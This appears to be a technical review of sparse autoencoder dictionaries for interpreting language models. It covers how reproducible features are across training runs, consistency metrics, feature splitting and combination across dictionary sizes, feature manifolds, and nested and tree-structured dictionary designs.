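All three reconstructions are perfect, but no decoder vector in one run has a similarity of 0.7 or more with any vector in another. In run A, switching off the first feature leaves (6, −8, 0), which has a large second entry that the original vector lacked. The feature therefore looks very important, largely because it was cancelling another one. In tests on four models, removing only the part of a top feature's contribution that lay outside the dominant direction caused 88 to 100 percent of the average damage.

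TopK does not favor run C as long as all these features fit within its limit of k, but a penalty on the sum of activations does. When Delisle and Tan added this penalty to their GPT-2 dictionaries, the share of the top 50 features that recurred rose from 6 to 95 percent, while sparsity and reconstruction error changed by less than 1 percent.

They also propose removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the recurrence of the top 50 features from 4–39.5 percent to 73–99.5 percent. With an existing dictionary, a researcher can exclude features that point partly along the dominant direction from the ranking, which raised recurrence to 77.5–96 percent.

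Choosing different features also improved the results of a verb agreement experiment. Delisle and Tan picked five features from the top 50 and tried to use them to switch the model between "is" and "are" without causing a switch when only a noun other than the subject had changed. After they removed the misleading features from the ranking, the success rate rose from 0 to 32 percent on Pythia-1.4B but reached only 9 percent on GPT-2.

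The two studies are compatible. The misleading features make up only about 1 percent of a dictionary's live features, and importance and recurrence have a weak positive correlation across the whole dictionary. Correcting the ranking doesn't make the whole dictionary much more reproducible, since 32 to 56 percent of all features still don't recur.

### What a consistency score of 0.80 means

Song and colleagues, who argue that high consistency is attainable, measure it as the average similarity over the best one-to-one pairing σ of two dictionaries' decoder vectors:

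consistency = average over i of |cos(aᵢ, a′_σ(i))|

Song and colleagues obtained an average similarity of 0.80 between paired features from retrained TopK dictionaries of 16,384 features on Pythia-160M. This does not mean that 80 percent of features recur. If 60 percent of the pairs had a similarity of 1 and the rest had 0.5, the average would be 0.80, but only 60 percent would pass the usual threshold. If every pair had a similarity of 0.8, all of them would pass. The reported score is also the highest from the several settings they tried for this design.

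More frequent features had higher similarity on average. The 127 rarest features had a mean similarity of 0.51, the 10,013 in the middle range 0.84, and the 33 most frequent 0.96. Features for rare concepts are therefore likely to be less consistent than the overall average.

Song and colleagues showed that features with similar vectors tend to have similar meanings. They had a language model describe both features in a pair and rate how alike the descriptions were on a scale from 1 to 10. Pairs with a vector similarity above 0.58, about five sixths of all pairs, averaged 8.3, and pairs below 0.11 averaged 1.7.

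### The same dictionary with different activations

Even two dictionaries with identical decoder vectors can activate different features on the same token. Suppose both contain the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), and each may use two features at a time. The vector (1.4, 1.4) equals 1.4 × (1, 0) + 1.4 × (0, 1) and also 1 × (0.6, 0.8) + 1 × (0.8, 0.6). If one encoder activated the first pair and the other the second, both would reconstruct the vector perfectly with no active features in common.

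Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore define consistency for activations as well as vectors. Let f(x) and f′(x) be the activations that two independently trained autoencoders give for the vector x, and D and D′ their decoder matrices. The design is nearly identifiable if, given unlimited training data, a single reordering Π makes both of these differences small:

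‖f(x) − Πf′(x)‖ ≤ ε₁ for almost every x

‖D − D′Πᵀ‖ ≤ ε₂

The reordering may also flip a feature's sign. Nelson and colleagues prove that the design is nearly identifiable if reconstruction error is low, features that fire together point in sufficiently different directions, and the data contain enough different combinations of features.

They then tested four designs on Pythia-160M, with 4,096 features and k = 40. The overlap in the table is the number of features active in both runs divided by the number active in at least one.

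| Design | Similarity of decoder vectors | Overlap of active features | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.166 |
| TopK by absolute value | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.177 |
| Absolute value, with a penalty on similar features | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.179 |
| As above, with a five-step encoder | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.148 |

For ordinary TopK, the average similarity between decoder vectors from different runs is about what Song and colleagues reported. But an overlap of 0.40 means two runs agree on only about 23 of the 40 active features for a typical token. The list of features active on a prompt is therefore less reproducible than the dictionary itself.

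Choosing the 40 largest scores by absolute value raises the agreement to about 31 features. It also allows negative activations, so one index covers both a direction and its opposite, and its description has to cover both. The last design reconstructed the activity best but agreed least from run to run. Nelson and colleagues think training fails to settle on the same solution each time, even though the encoder is expressive enough to represent one.

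### Training methods that improve consistency

Jedryszek and Crook add a penalty on the squared size of the autoencoder's weights. On Pythia-70M, this raised the share of live features that met the strict criterion from under 2 percent to about 35 percent. The penalty also caused about 90 percent of the features to collapse, leaving 1,699 live ones out of 16,384 in one dictionary. The number of shared features therefore rose from fewer than 330 to about 600. The original share of under 2 percent was unusually low. Lim and colleagues found 64 percent of features stable at the same layer of the same model without any such penalty, though they used the looser criterion.

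Jedryszek and Crook also tried to steer the model's text by adding a feature's decoder vector to the model's activity. The success rate rose from 6.3 percent to 13.0 percent with the penalised dictionary, but only 185 of the 300 features sampled from that dictionary had a usable description, compared with all 300 from the other. If features without a description count as failures, the rate rises to 8 percent instead. They suspect that much of the benefit comes from having fewer features, but did not test whether training a smaller dictionary from the start would work as well.

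Another approach links each feature's encoder vector to its decoder vector. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, require their dot product to be exactly 1 for every feature. Training adjusts a free vector z, and the encoder vector is

e = z + ((1 − z · d) / ‖d‖²) d

If d is (1, 0) and z is (0.2, 0.5), then e is (1, 0.5), and e · d is 1. Fixing e · d at 1 leaves the encoder less freedom to differ between runs. On Gemma 2 2B, this constraint made the decoder vectors of separate runs more alike. It also improved reconstruction in most settings and nearly eliminated dead features, without extra computation. Brzozowski and Chung tested it on two fairly small models, so whether it helps larger ones is unknown.

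Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, remove the encoder altogether. Their method, ConSDL, solves a small optimisation problem for every activity vector x, searching for non-negative activations a that minimise

½‖x − Da − c‖² + λ(a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ)

In the example with four decoder vectors, both solutions reconstruct (1.4, 1.4) perfectly, but the activations add up to 2.8 in the first and 2 in the second, so the penalty would favour the second in every run. ConSDL then readjusts the sizes of the chosen activations without the penalty, updates the decoder, and discourages features that fire together from pointing in similar directions.

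Choi and colleagues compared ConSDL with six other designs on two language models and two image models. Averaged over all settings, ConSDL's decoder vectors had a similarity of 0.84 between runs, and the activations of matched features had a correlation of 0.78. These scores are 18 and 36 percent above the average of the other designs, but only 1.9 and 13.3 percent above the best of them on each measure.

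Training takes longer because the method has to solve the problem again for each vector, and Choi and colleagues have not tested it on models with billions of parameters. The method also changes what an index refers to. A feature no longer has its own encoder vector. Its activation depends on the rest of the dictionary, as under TopK, and also on λ and the solver's settings.

Gerasimov and colleagues combine features from several dictionaries without changing how those dictionaries are trained. They pool the features, remove near-duplicates, build a new dictionary from the ones that reappear most often, and train it briefly. The new dictionary reconstructed activity about as well as an ordinary one and contained far fewer unstable features, but the method requires training several dictionaries to get one. During the final training, some features moved towards less reproducible directions,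 which suggests that those directions help with reconstruction.

### A reproducible dictionary can still be wrong

If two runs give different lists of features, they can't both have found the one true list, so Nelson and colleagues treat consistency between runs as a prerequisite for finding it. Choi and colleagues compared several autoencoder designs on artificial data built from known features. They found a correlation of 0.90 between how well runs agreed with each other and how well they recovered the true directions. For activations, the correlation was 0.99. However, these data were built as sparse sums of fixed directions, and a language model's activity may not have that structure.

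A dictionary can also recover the true features without being fully reproducible. In one of Song and colleagues' experiments, the data had 80 true features and the dictionary had 160 features. The dictionary features that best matched the true ones had an average similarity to them of 0.95, but the average similarity between runs was only 0.77 because each run used its spare features differently.

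A flawed feature that recurs is more worrying for anyone relying on recurrence. Feature absorption lowers the training loss, so training favors features like "starts with S, except 'short'" in every run. If every run learned this feature, it would recur perfectly and still miss "short" each time.

Dictionaries can also agree because they started from the same values. Two dictionaries with the same frozen random decoder, for example, would have identical decoder vectors that neither had learned. Brzozowski and Chung report a less extreme case in the archetypal sparse autoencoder, an earlier design that builds its features from examples in the data. They found that its apparently high stability came from giving every run the same starting values.

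Duplicate features can also raise a consistency score. In a version of ConSDL without the penalty on similar features, the decoder vectors for Pythia-160M had an average similarity of 0.84 between runs, but about a quarter of the 12,288 features were near-copies of others. With the penalty, the duplicates disappeared and the score fell to 0.81. A consistency score is easier to trust when the study also reports the number of duplicates and starts each run from different weights.

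### Results that do not need a recurring feature

Some findings can be replicated without recovering the same feature. In *PHYSSAE*, Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026) studied small networks trained to solve physics equations. For each of six sets of equations, they trained three networks from different seeds and three dictionaries of 512 features on each network, for a total of 54 dictionaries. They looked for features that track physical quantities, such as the steepness of a shock wave.

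In each dictionary they selected the feature whose activation correlated best with the quantity, then subtracted that feature's contribution from the network's activity:

new activity = old activity − α × activation × decoder vector

The resulting change in the network's solution was 1.2 to 4.2 times as spatially concentrated as the change from removing a component found by standard statistical methods. For quantities with a clear spatial structure, the selected features also had more localised effects than randomly chosen ones.

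These findings are about whichever feature best tracks a quantity, selected separately in each dictionary, so they can hold across runs even if the selected features have different indices and decoder vectors that don't match. To repeat the experiment, another research group would need the selection rule and the intervention, but not the original feature. But a claim that feature 212 tracks the shock wave applies only to the dictionary that contains that feature, unless someone matches it to features in other runs.

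## What happens to features when the dictionary is made larger

The second half of premise 5, that a dictionary of another size would find the same unit, holds for only some features. Researchers choose the number of features before training starts, and nothing in the model determines that number. If they train a larger dictionary on the same activity, some of the old features reappear almost unchanged, and others are replaced by several narrower ones. The larger dictionary also has features that combine two old ones, and features for concepts that the smaller dictionary missed.

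### Feature splitting

Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512, 4,096 and 16,384 features on the same one-layer model. The smallest has a single feature for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. This feature, A/0/45, seems to fire on every token of such a string. In the middle dictionary, three features jointly cover the same text:

| Identifier | What it mainly fires on |
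|---|---|
| A/1/2357 | Letters in base64 |
| A/1/2364 | Digits in base64 |
| A/1/1544 | Base64 that encodes ordinary (ASCII) text |

The largest dictionary has many more. This replacement of one feature by several narrower ones is feature splitting.

The narrower features divide the old one in a meaningful way. The digit feature gives less support to a digit as the next token because two digits in a row would normally form a single token, so a token with one digit is rarely followed by another. The third feature puzzled Bricken and colleagues until they noticed that it responded strongly to "ICAgICAg", which decodes to six spaces. They hadn't expected the model to distinguish kinds of base64.

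Splitting is a relation between two dictionaries and changes neither. Training the larger dictionary leaves A/0/45 with the same weights, it fires on the same text, and its description is still as good. The larger dictionary shows that the level of detail was a choice. The number of base64 features in the model is one, three or more, depending on the dictionary. In the dictionaries that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, a single "San Francisco" feature in the dictionary with 1 million features becomes two in the one with 4 million and eleven in the one with 34 million.

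Bricken and colleagues traced features for technical writing across their three dictionaries and found that features both split and merge from one size to the next, so they don't form a strict tree. The smallest dictionary has a feature for "the" in mathematical prose, which promotes general words such as "denominator" and "theorem". Related features in the largest dictionary are specific to a field. One for machine learning promotes "dataset" and "classifier", and one for abstract algebra promotes "quotient" and "subgroup".

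### Concepts that only a larger dictionary contains

Some features in a larger dictionary have no related feature in a smaller one. Templeton and colleagues found a group of earthquake features in their two larger dictionaries, but nothing related among the nearest features in the smallest. Even their largest dictionary was incomplete. They found features in it for only about 60 percent of the London boroughs, although Claude 3 Sonnet could list them all.

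Whether a concept gets its own feature depends largely on how common it is. Templeton and colleagues checked this for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. As a rough rule, a dictionary with N live features had an even chance of containing a feature for a concept that appears once in every N tokens. Their largest dictionary had about 12 million live features, so it had an even chance of containing a feature for a concept that appears about once in 12 million tokens. For a concept that appears once in a billion tokens, the same chance would require about a billion live features.

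The reconstruction can contain information about a concept even when the dictionary has no single feature for it. Templeton and colleagues point out that a feature for large non-capital cities and another for places in New York state would together specify New York City. In that case, a researcher looking for one identifier for the city would find none.

### Three requirements for canonical units

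If Bricken and colleagues' conjecture about an idealized set of features is right, features eventually stop splitting as the dictionary grows, and a dictionary's size affects only how detailed its summary of that set is.

Leask and colleagues tested the hope behind this conjecture, which is that dictionaries find canonical units. Each of the three requirements for such a set can fail in its own way:

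| Requirement | Meaning | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Unique | There is only one such set | Dictionaries of different sizes contain different features |
| Complete | The set leaves nothing out | Adding features from another dictionary improves it |
| Atomic | No member divides further | A few simpler parts can rebuild a feature |

The study used eight dictionaries for the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 small, doubling in size from 768 to 98,304 features. It also used two Gemma Scope dictionaries, with 16,384 and 32,768 features, for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. From the smallest GPT-2 dictionary to the largest, the squared error fell from 2.72 to 1.14, while the average number of active features stayed between 35 and 44.

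### Stitching two dictionaries together

Stitching tests whether a dictionary is complete by adding features to it from another dictionary. Bussmann and Leask described the method in a post, *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*. Suppose the model's activity is (1, 1) and the small dictionary reconstructs it as (1, 0), a squared error of 1. If a feature from the large dictionary contributes (0, 1), the error falls to zero because the feature adds missing information. If it contributes (1, 0) instead, the reconstruction becomes (2, 0) and the error rises to 2, because the feature duplicates information already in the small dictionary.

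There are too many combinations to test them all, so Leask and colleagues sort the larger dictionary's features by their decoder vectors. For each feature, they find the highest cosine similarity with any feature of the smaller dictionary. They call features above a threshold reconstruction features, because these repeat the smaller dictionary's information in a finer or sparser form, and they call the rest novel features.

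Bussmann and Leask give the results of adding each feature of the 1,536-feature dictionary, one at a time, to the 768-feature one, with a threshold of 0.7:

| Type of feature | Error fell | Error rose |
|---|---|---|
| Novel (657) | 628 | 29 |
| Reconstruction (879) | 281 | 598 |

Adding all 657 novel features from the larger dictionary to the smaller one cut the error by almost 10 percent, so the smaller dictionary was incomplete. For example, feature 903 of the larger dictionary fires on "make sure", while the closest feature in the smaller one has a similarity of only 0.35 and fires on words like "suggest" and "note". When feature 903 is active, the smaller dictionary's error is 0.589 higher than usual, about twice the larger dictionary's increase of 0.293.

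The threshold is more reliable when it classes a feature as novel than when it classes one as a repeat (a reconstruction feature). Nearly all the features classed as novel reduced the error, but so did about a third of those classed as repeats. Bussmann and Leask describe the threshold of 0.7 as somewhat arbitrary, and the Gemma Scope dictionaries needed a threshold of 0.4. A feature whose best match has a similarity of 0.5 would therefore count as novel under the 0.7 threshold but as a repeat in the Gemma Scope dictionaries.

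Novel features could also arise by chance, since retraining alone changes some features. Leask and colleagues controlled for this by comparing dictionaries of the same size, where 94 percent of features had a counterpart above 0.7. In the pair above, only 57 percent of the larger dictionary's features had one, so most of the novelty comes from the change of size.

The result also depends on which dictionary the comparison starts from. *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* (2025), which studies a model of chemical structures, started from the smaller dictionary and measured how many of its features also appear in the larger one. In early layers, more than 80 percent had a match with a similarity above 0.9, which helps anyone who wants to find an old feature again in a larger dictionary. A large share of the larger dictionary's features can still be novel, because it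 can keep most of the old features and add many others.

### Colours and shapes

Reconstruction features can't be added to the smaller dictionary on their own, so Leask and colleagues swap them for features already in it. They link two features whenever their similarity exceeds the threshold, and swap each linked group as a block. Some features of a larger dictionary were linked to several features of the smaller one, which splitting alone can't explain. These features from the larger dictionary appeared to be combinations of the features they were linked to.

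For example, a model might represent three colours (red, green and blue) and three shapes (circle, square and triangle). A dictionary of six features might have one for each colour and one for each shape. A dictionary of nine might instead have one for each combination, such as "blue square". A blue square would activate two features in the smaller dictionary and one in the larger.

Suppose the six parts are perpendicular vectors of length one. If "blue" is (1, 0) and "square" is (0, 1), the activity on a blue square is (1, 1):

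| Dictionary | Decoder vectors used | Activations | Active features | Sum of activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six features | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Nine features | (0.707, 0.707) | 1.41 | 1 | 1.41 |

A dictionary can reconstruct a blue square perfectly with two features, "blue" and "square", or with a single "blue square" feature. Every common training rule favours the single feature. It lowers penalties on the sum of activations and on the number of active features, and under TopK it lets another feature be active. This holds even if the model computes colour and shape separately and never uses "blue square" as a unit.

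A small dictionary avoids combined features such as "blue square" mainly because it has too few features to cover all the combinations. Ten colours and ten shapes need 20 separate features but 100 combined ones. Combined features also work badly when the strengths of their parts vary independently. If blue has strength 2 and square has strength 1, the closest approximation using only a "blue square" feature is 1.5 for each, with a squared error of 0.5.

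No one-to-one table can translate the old identifiers into the new ones, because "blue" corresponds to three features of the larger dictionary and "blue square" corresponds to two features of the smaller one. An algorithm that forces a one-to-one matching would pair the six old features with six of the nine new ones, assign "blue" arbitrarily to one of the three blue shapes, and leave three combinations unmatched.

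A threshold doesn't resolve the problem. "Blue square" has a cosine similarity of 0.707 with both "blue" and "square". At a threshold of 0.7, all nine combinations count as repeats, and the links connect all fifteen features into one group that can only be swapped as a whole. At 0.71, all nine count as novel, even though the vectors are the same.

### Recording shares instead of pairs

Suvorikova and colleagues calculate what fraction of each old feature goes to each new one, instead of matching features in pairs. They weight each feature by its average squared activation, then redistribute one dictionary's total weight over the other's features. They choose the redistribution that minimizes the sum, over all moves, of the weight moved multiplied by the dissimilarity between the two features. If all nine combinations of colour and shape are equally common, about a third of the weight of "blue"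 should go to each blue shape, and each blue shape should receive about half of its weight from "blue" and half from the feature for its shape.

They also work out what a clean split looks like. Suppose an old feature splits into features that never fire together, each copying its activation on one part of the text. If one of them takes a share s of the old feature's weight, the similarity between their activations is

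similarity = √s

Suppose three new features divide up the activity of one old feature. With shares of 60, 30 and 10 percent, their similarities to the old feature are 0.77, 0.55 and 0.32. With equal shares, each similarity is 0.58, so a researcher who requires 0.7 would conclude that the old feature has no counterpart, although the three new features together cover its activity exactly.

This result describes an ideal case. In a full dictionary, every other feature can take some of the same weight, so the shares are less clean. They also depend on the text used to measure them. Still, unlike a list of matched pairs, a list of shares can represent a split or a combination.

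### Taking features apart

If a large dictionary's features are combinations, it should be possible to break them down. Leask and colleagues tried this by training a second sparse autoencoder, which they call a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder vectors of one GPT-2 dictionary. The meta-SAE had 2,304 features and used about four of them to rebuild each vector.

The feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts that respond to science and scientists, famous people, Germany, space and astronomy, electricity, and words that start with a capital E. The feature for "Android operating system" broke down into parts for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. Some of these parts have an obvious connection to the original feature, while others are only loosely associated with it.

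To test the parts across more features, Leask and colleagues gave a language model the descriptions of a feature's parts and asked which of five features they belonged to. It chose correctly for 73 percent of 1,000 features, compared with the 20 percent expected from guessing. The test slightly favors a correct answer because each part's description was based on the features that use it, including the one being tested. But about 85 features use each part on average (49,152 × 4 / 2,304), so any one feature should have had little influence on the description.

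The parts also resembled the features of an ordinary dictionary of similar size. When Leask and colleagues replaced each part with the most similar feature from such a dictionary and retrained only the encoder, reconstruction got only slightly worse. This result is the best evidence that large dictionaries recombine features that small ones contain.

The meta-SAE explained 55 percent of the variance in the decoder vectors. The components "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person" would also fit Max Planck, so whatever distinguishes Einstein may lie in the unexplained 45 percent. The experiment shows that many features share simpler components, but not that they consist only of those components or that the model uses them as its basic units.

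None of the dictionaries tested meets all three requirements for canonical units. Small dictionaries are incomplete, many features in large ones are divisible, and dictionaries of different sizes contain different sets of features. Leask and colleagues say they are uncertain whether canonical units exist, and note that they studied only two language models and no dictionaries as large as those for Claude 3 Sonnet.

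### Does splitting reveal the model's structure?

A finer feature may correspond to a distinction that the model makes. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that it may instead improve the dictionary's training score without recovering anything more. The base64 features have different effects on the next token, which suggests that they correspond to distinctions the model makes. The colour and shape example shows how finer features can improve only the score.

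*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) argues that when a general feature splits and disappears in a larger dictionary, it is probably a mistake to conclude that the model doesn't represent the general category. Dictionary learning assumes that activity is a sparse sum of separate parts, and under that assumption it will split a hierarchy whether or not the model uses the general category.

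A dictionary with fewer features than there are concepts can reduce its error by merging concepts that tend to occur together into one feature, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* calls hedging. The six-feature dictionary for colours and shapes is therefore not typical of small dictionaries, and always choosing the smaller size doesn't prevent distorted features.

### Concepts with no natural pieces

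Some concepts, such as temperature or the year, vary continuously, and a model may represent them along a curve or surface instead of a single direction. Researchers call such a shape a feature manifold. A dictionary consists of separate directions, so it has to approximate the shape with several features, and how many it uses depends on the dictionary's size.

A circle is the simplest case. Suppose the activity is always a point at distance 1 from the origin. A dictionary with four decoder vectors, along the two axes in both directions, can reconstruct every point. A point halfway between two of them, at (0.707, 0.707), needs two activations of 0.707, which add up to 1.41. More vectors reduce this worst case:

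| Evenly spaced features | Angle between neighbours | Largest sum of activations |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90° | 1.41 |
| 8 | 45° | 1.08 |
| 24 | 15° | 1.01 |

In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained dictionaries of 4, 8 and 24 features on such a circle. As the dictionary grew, each feature covered a smaller arc, and the loss kept falling slightly.

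The boundaries between arcs of the circle are arbitrary. If we turn all eight vectors by 22.5 degrees, the loss stays the same, but each feature fires on a different arc. The old and new vectors have a similarity of 0.92, so they would still count as matches under the usual threshold. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, suggest that these arbitrary boundaries also explain some of the differences between training runs.

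Michaud and colleagues were mainly worried that dictionaries would spend their capacity on a few common manifolds and never reach rarer concepts. They model this with two numbers. The frequency of the i-th most common concept falls in proportion to i^−(1+α), and the loss on one concept falls in proportion to n^−β when n features share it. If β is larger than α, the number of concepts found grows in proportion to the dictionary's size N. If β is smaller,

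concepts found ∝ N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the exponent is 0.7, so a dictionary ten times larger would find only about five times as many concepts. In one simulation, a dictionary of 100 million features found only 3 million concepts, because most of its features went to a single very common manifold.

Michaud and colleagues give the best argument that real dictionaries avoid this. When they let the distance from the origin vary, as it probably does in real models, the dictionaries stopped adding features at about two per dimension. They also looked for crowded directions in Gemma Scope dictionaries and found only 10 to 100 features that had a neighbour with a similarity above 0.97. In the dictionary they examined closely, those neighbours were all dead. They leave the question open because nobody knows the true frequencies of concepts or the shapes that models use.

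### Years and weekdays in a real model

Bhalla and colleagues examined how dictionaries represent continuous concepts. They took activity from layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B on text that varied in one respect, such as the day of the week, the year, the temperature or a colour. The resulting points formed smooth curves and surfaces. These shapes also matter to the model's output. Moving the activity gradually from the average for "Wednesday" to the average for "Thursday" changed the next-token probabilities gradually too.

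Bhalla and colleagues then trained dictionaries of five designs, at two sizes and three levels of sparsity. Ideally, a small fixed group of features, about as many as the shape has dimensions, would reconstruct every point of a shape. None of the designs achieved this on average. The reconstruction kept improving as they added features, and levelled off only at a much larger number. The features covered overlapping parts of each shape, with much redundancy, which they call dilution.

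For calendar years, most of the dictionaries had some features that tracked the last digit, firing on every tenth year, and others that carried information about the decade. For days of the week, features specialised in particular days, but the boundaries between them varied by dictionary design. A description such as "years ending in 7" can be accurate but give little idea that the model represents a position in time.

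A larger dictionary can also split one feature into several narrower ones. In the comments on their stitching post, Bussmann and Leask report that a single weekday feature in the 768-feature GPT-2 dictionary becomes separate features for individual days in the 49,152-feature one. The old feature's vector is close to the average of the new ones. The larger dictionary also has features that each respond to several days.

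A researcher who wants to study the whole shape has to find the group of features that covers it. Bhalla and colleagues took three features each for colours, days and temperature and tried five ways of sorting them back into their groups. Sorting by the similarity of decoder vectors failed, as did sorting by the correlation between activations. The best results came from measuring how often one feature fires when another does, and from a statistical model that estimates which pairs directly promote or suppress each other.

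Applied to a whole dictionary without labels, that model recovered the groups for temperature, colours and political bias, along with an unexpected group for degrees of uncertainty in scientific measurement. Bhalla and colleagues still call the approach a workaround, because many features respond to a mixture of things, which blurs the groups. Their result is also a reason for caution about stitching, which relies on decoder similarity, because a feature that covers a new part of an old shape could have low similarity to every old feature and be counted as novel.

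### Choosing a size for the task

Leask and colleagues advise choosing a dictionary size to suit the task. They compared their GPT-2 dictionaries on two kinds of task. In the first, they used the single best feature to classify text, for example by language or by the sentiment of a review. The best dictionary size varied across datasets, with no simple trend. In the second, they switched off features to remove one concept while leaving others alone. Larger dictionaries tended to do worse at this, though not with every increase in size.

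No dictionary size is correct in general, and Leask and colleagues acknowledge that their methods can't determine in advance which size to use. If a researcher tries eight dictionaries and reports the one that worked, readers need to know about that choice.

Another option is to combine dictionaries of different sizes. Bussmann and Leask built "Frankenstein" dictionaries by collecting the novel features from each size in turn and then retraining the decoder. One with 40,214 features reconstructed activity better than the original with 98,304. The comparison is not quite fair, though, because the Frankenstein dictionaries use many more features at a time. One with 10,485 features had about 110 active per token, compared with 44 for the ordinary dictionary of 12,288.

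### Nested dictionaries

Newer designs try to keep general and specific features in the same dictionary. In the Matryoshka design, named after Russian nesting dolls, a small dictionary forms the first part of a larger one, which forms the first part of a still larger one. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* uses five sizes for Gemma 2 2B: 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. Training adds up the error at every size:

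loss = sum over sizes m of ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

where x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m features alone. (The full loss also has a small term that revives dead features.)

This removes much of the reward for combinations. Suppose the six colour and shape features come first and "blue square" comes later. If "blue square" fires instead of "blue" and "square", the full dictionary reconstructs (1, 1) perfectly, but the first six features contribute nothing, so the smallest dictionary has an error of 2. If "blue" and "square" fire instead, the error is zero at both sizes, and "blue square" cannot reduce it further.

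The table compares a nested dictionary with an ordinary BatchTopK dictionary of the same size, both with an average of 40 active features per token. The absorption rate measures how often a specific feature keeps a general one from activating.

| Measure | Nested | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate on first letters | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Features needed per first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |

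The nested dictionary's decoder vectors were also less similar to one another, which suggests fewer combinations, and switching off the features for one concept disturbed other concepts less. As the dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features, the nested design performed as well or better on almost every measure, while other designs often got worse. The nested design took about 50 percent longer to train, though.

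In a nested dictionary, an index carries a little information about the feature. Feature 500, for example, is one of the first 2,048 features, which make up the smallest dictionary. It had to be useful there, so it probably represents something general. The order of features within each block is still arbitrary.

With a Matryoshka dictionary, the researcher still chooses the level of detail by picking the five sizes, and other sizes could produce other general features. The design also doesn't solve the problem of continuous concepts, since Bhalla and colleagues found dilution in five designs, including Matryoshka dictionaries.

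### Tree-structured dictionaries

A nested dictionary doesn't record which specific feature belongs under which general one. Researchers usually work this out afterwards by looking for a general feature, the parent, that fires whenever a specific one, the child, does. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) shows that this method can pair unrelated features. In one dictionary, feature 1343 responds to expressions of time such as "today" and "morning", but it also fires weakly whenever feature 15275 does, and that feature responds to "Republican" and "Democrat".

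Their own design builds the tree into the dictionary. Every feature below the top level has an assigned parent, and

activation = fᵢ if the parent fires, and 0 otherwise

Training sums the reconstruction errors from each level, as in the nested design, which pushes parent and child features to represent related things. The training code periodically moves dead child features to parents that need more detail.

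Cao and colleagues compared the tree and nested designs on layer 5 of GPT-2 small, with about 24,600 features each. To check a parent-child pair, they trained a linear probe to find the direction of the child's concept, and accepted the pair only if the parent's and child's decoder vectors were both among the five closest to that direction. The tree dictionaries contained substantially more valid pairs than the nested ones. They also reconstructed activity better and did about as well on splitting and absorption, though their decoder vectors were slightly more alike. Children of the same parent fired together less than 3 percent of the time, so they did divide the parent's concept between them.

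The design has more dead features than other designs, and some of its pairs still fail the test. The tree is also restrictive because each feature can have only one parent. "Blue square" belongs under both "blue" and "square", and Bricken and colleagues had already found features that merge as well as split.

In a dictionary organized as a tree, a feature's activation depends on its parent's activation and on that of every feature above the parent, so the feature's own weights are not enough to compute it. Anyone who publishes an index from such a dictionary therefore has to include the list of parents in the identifier. The list has to be the final version, because the training code may have moved the feature within the tree several times.
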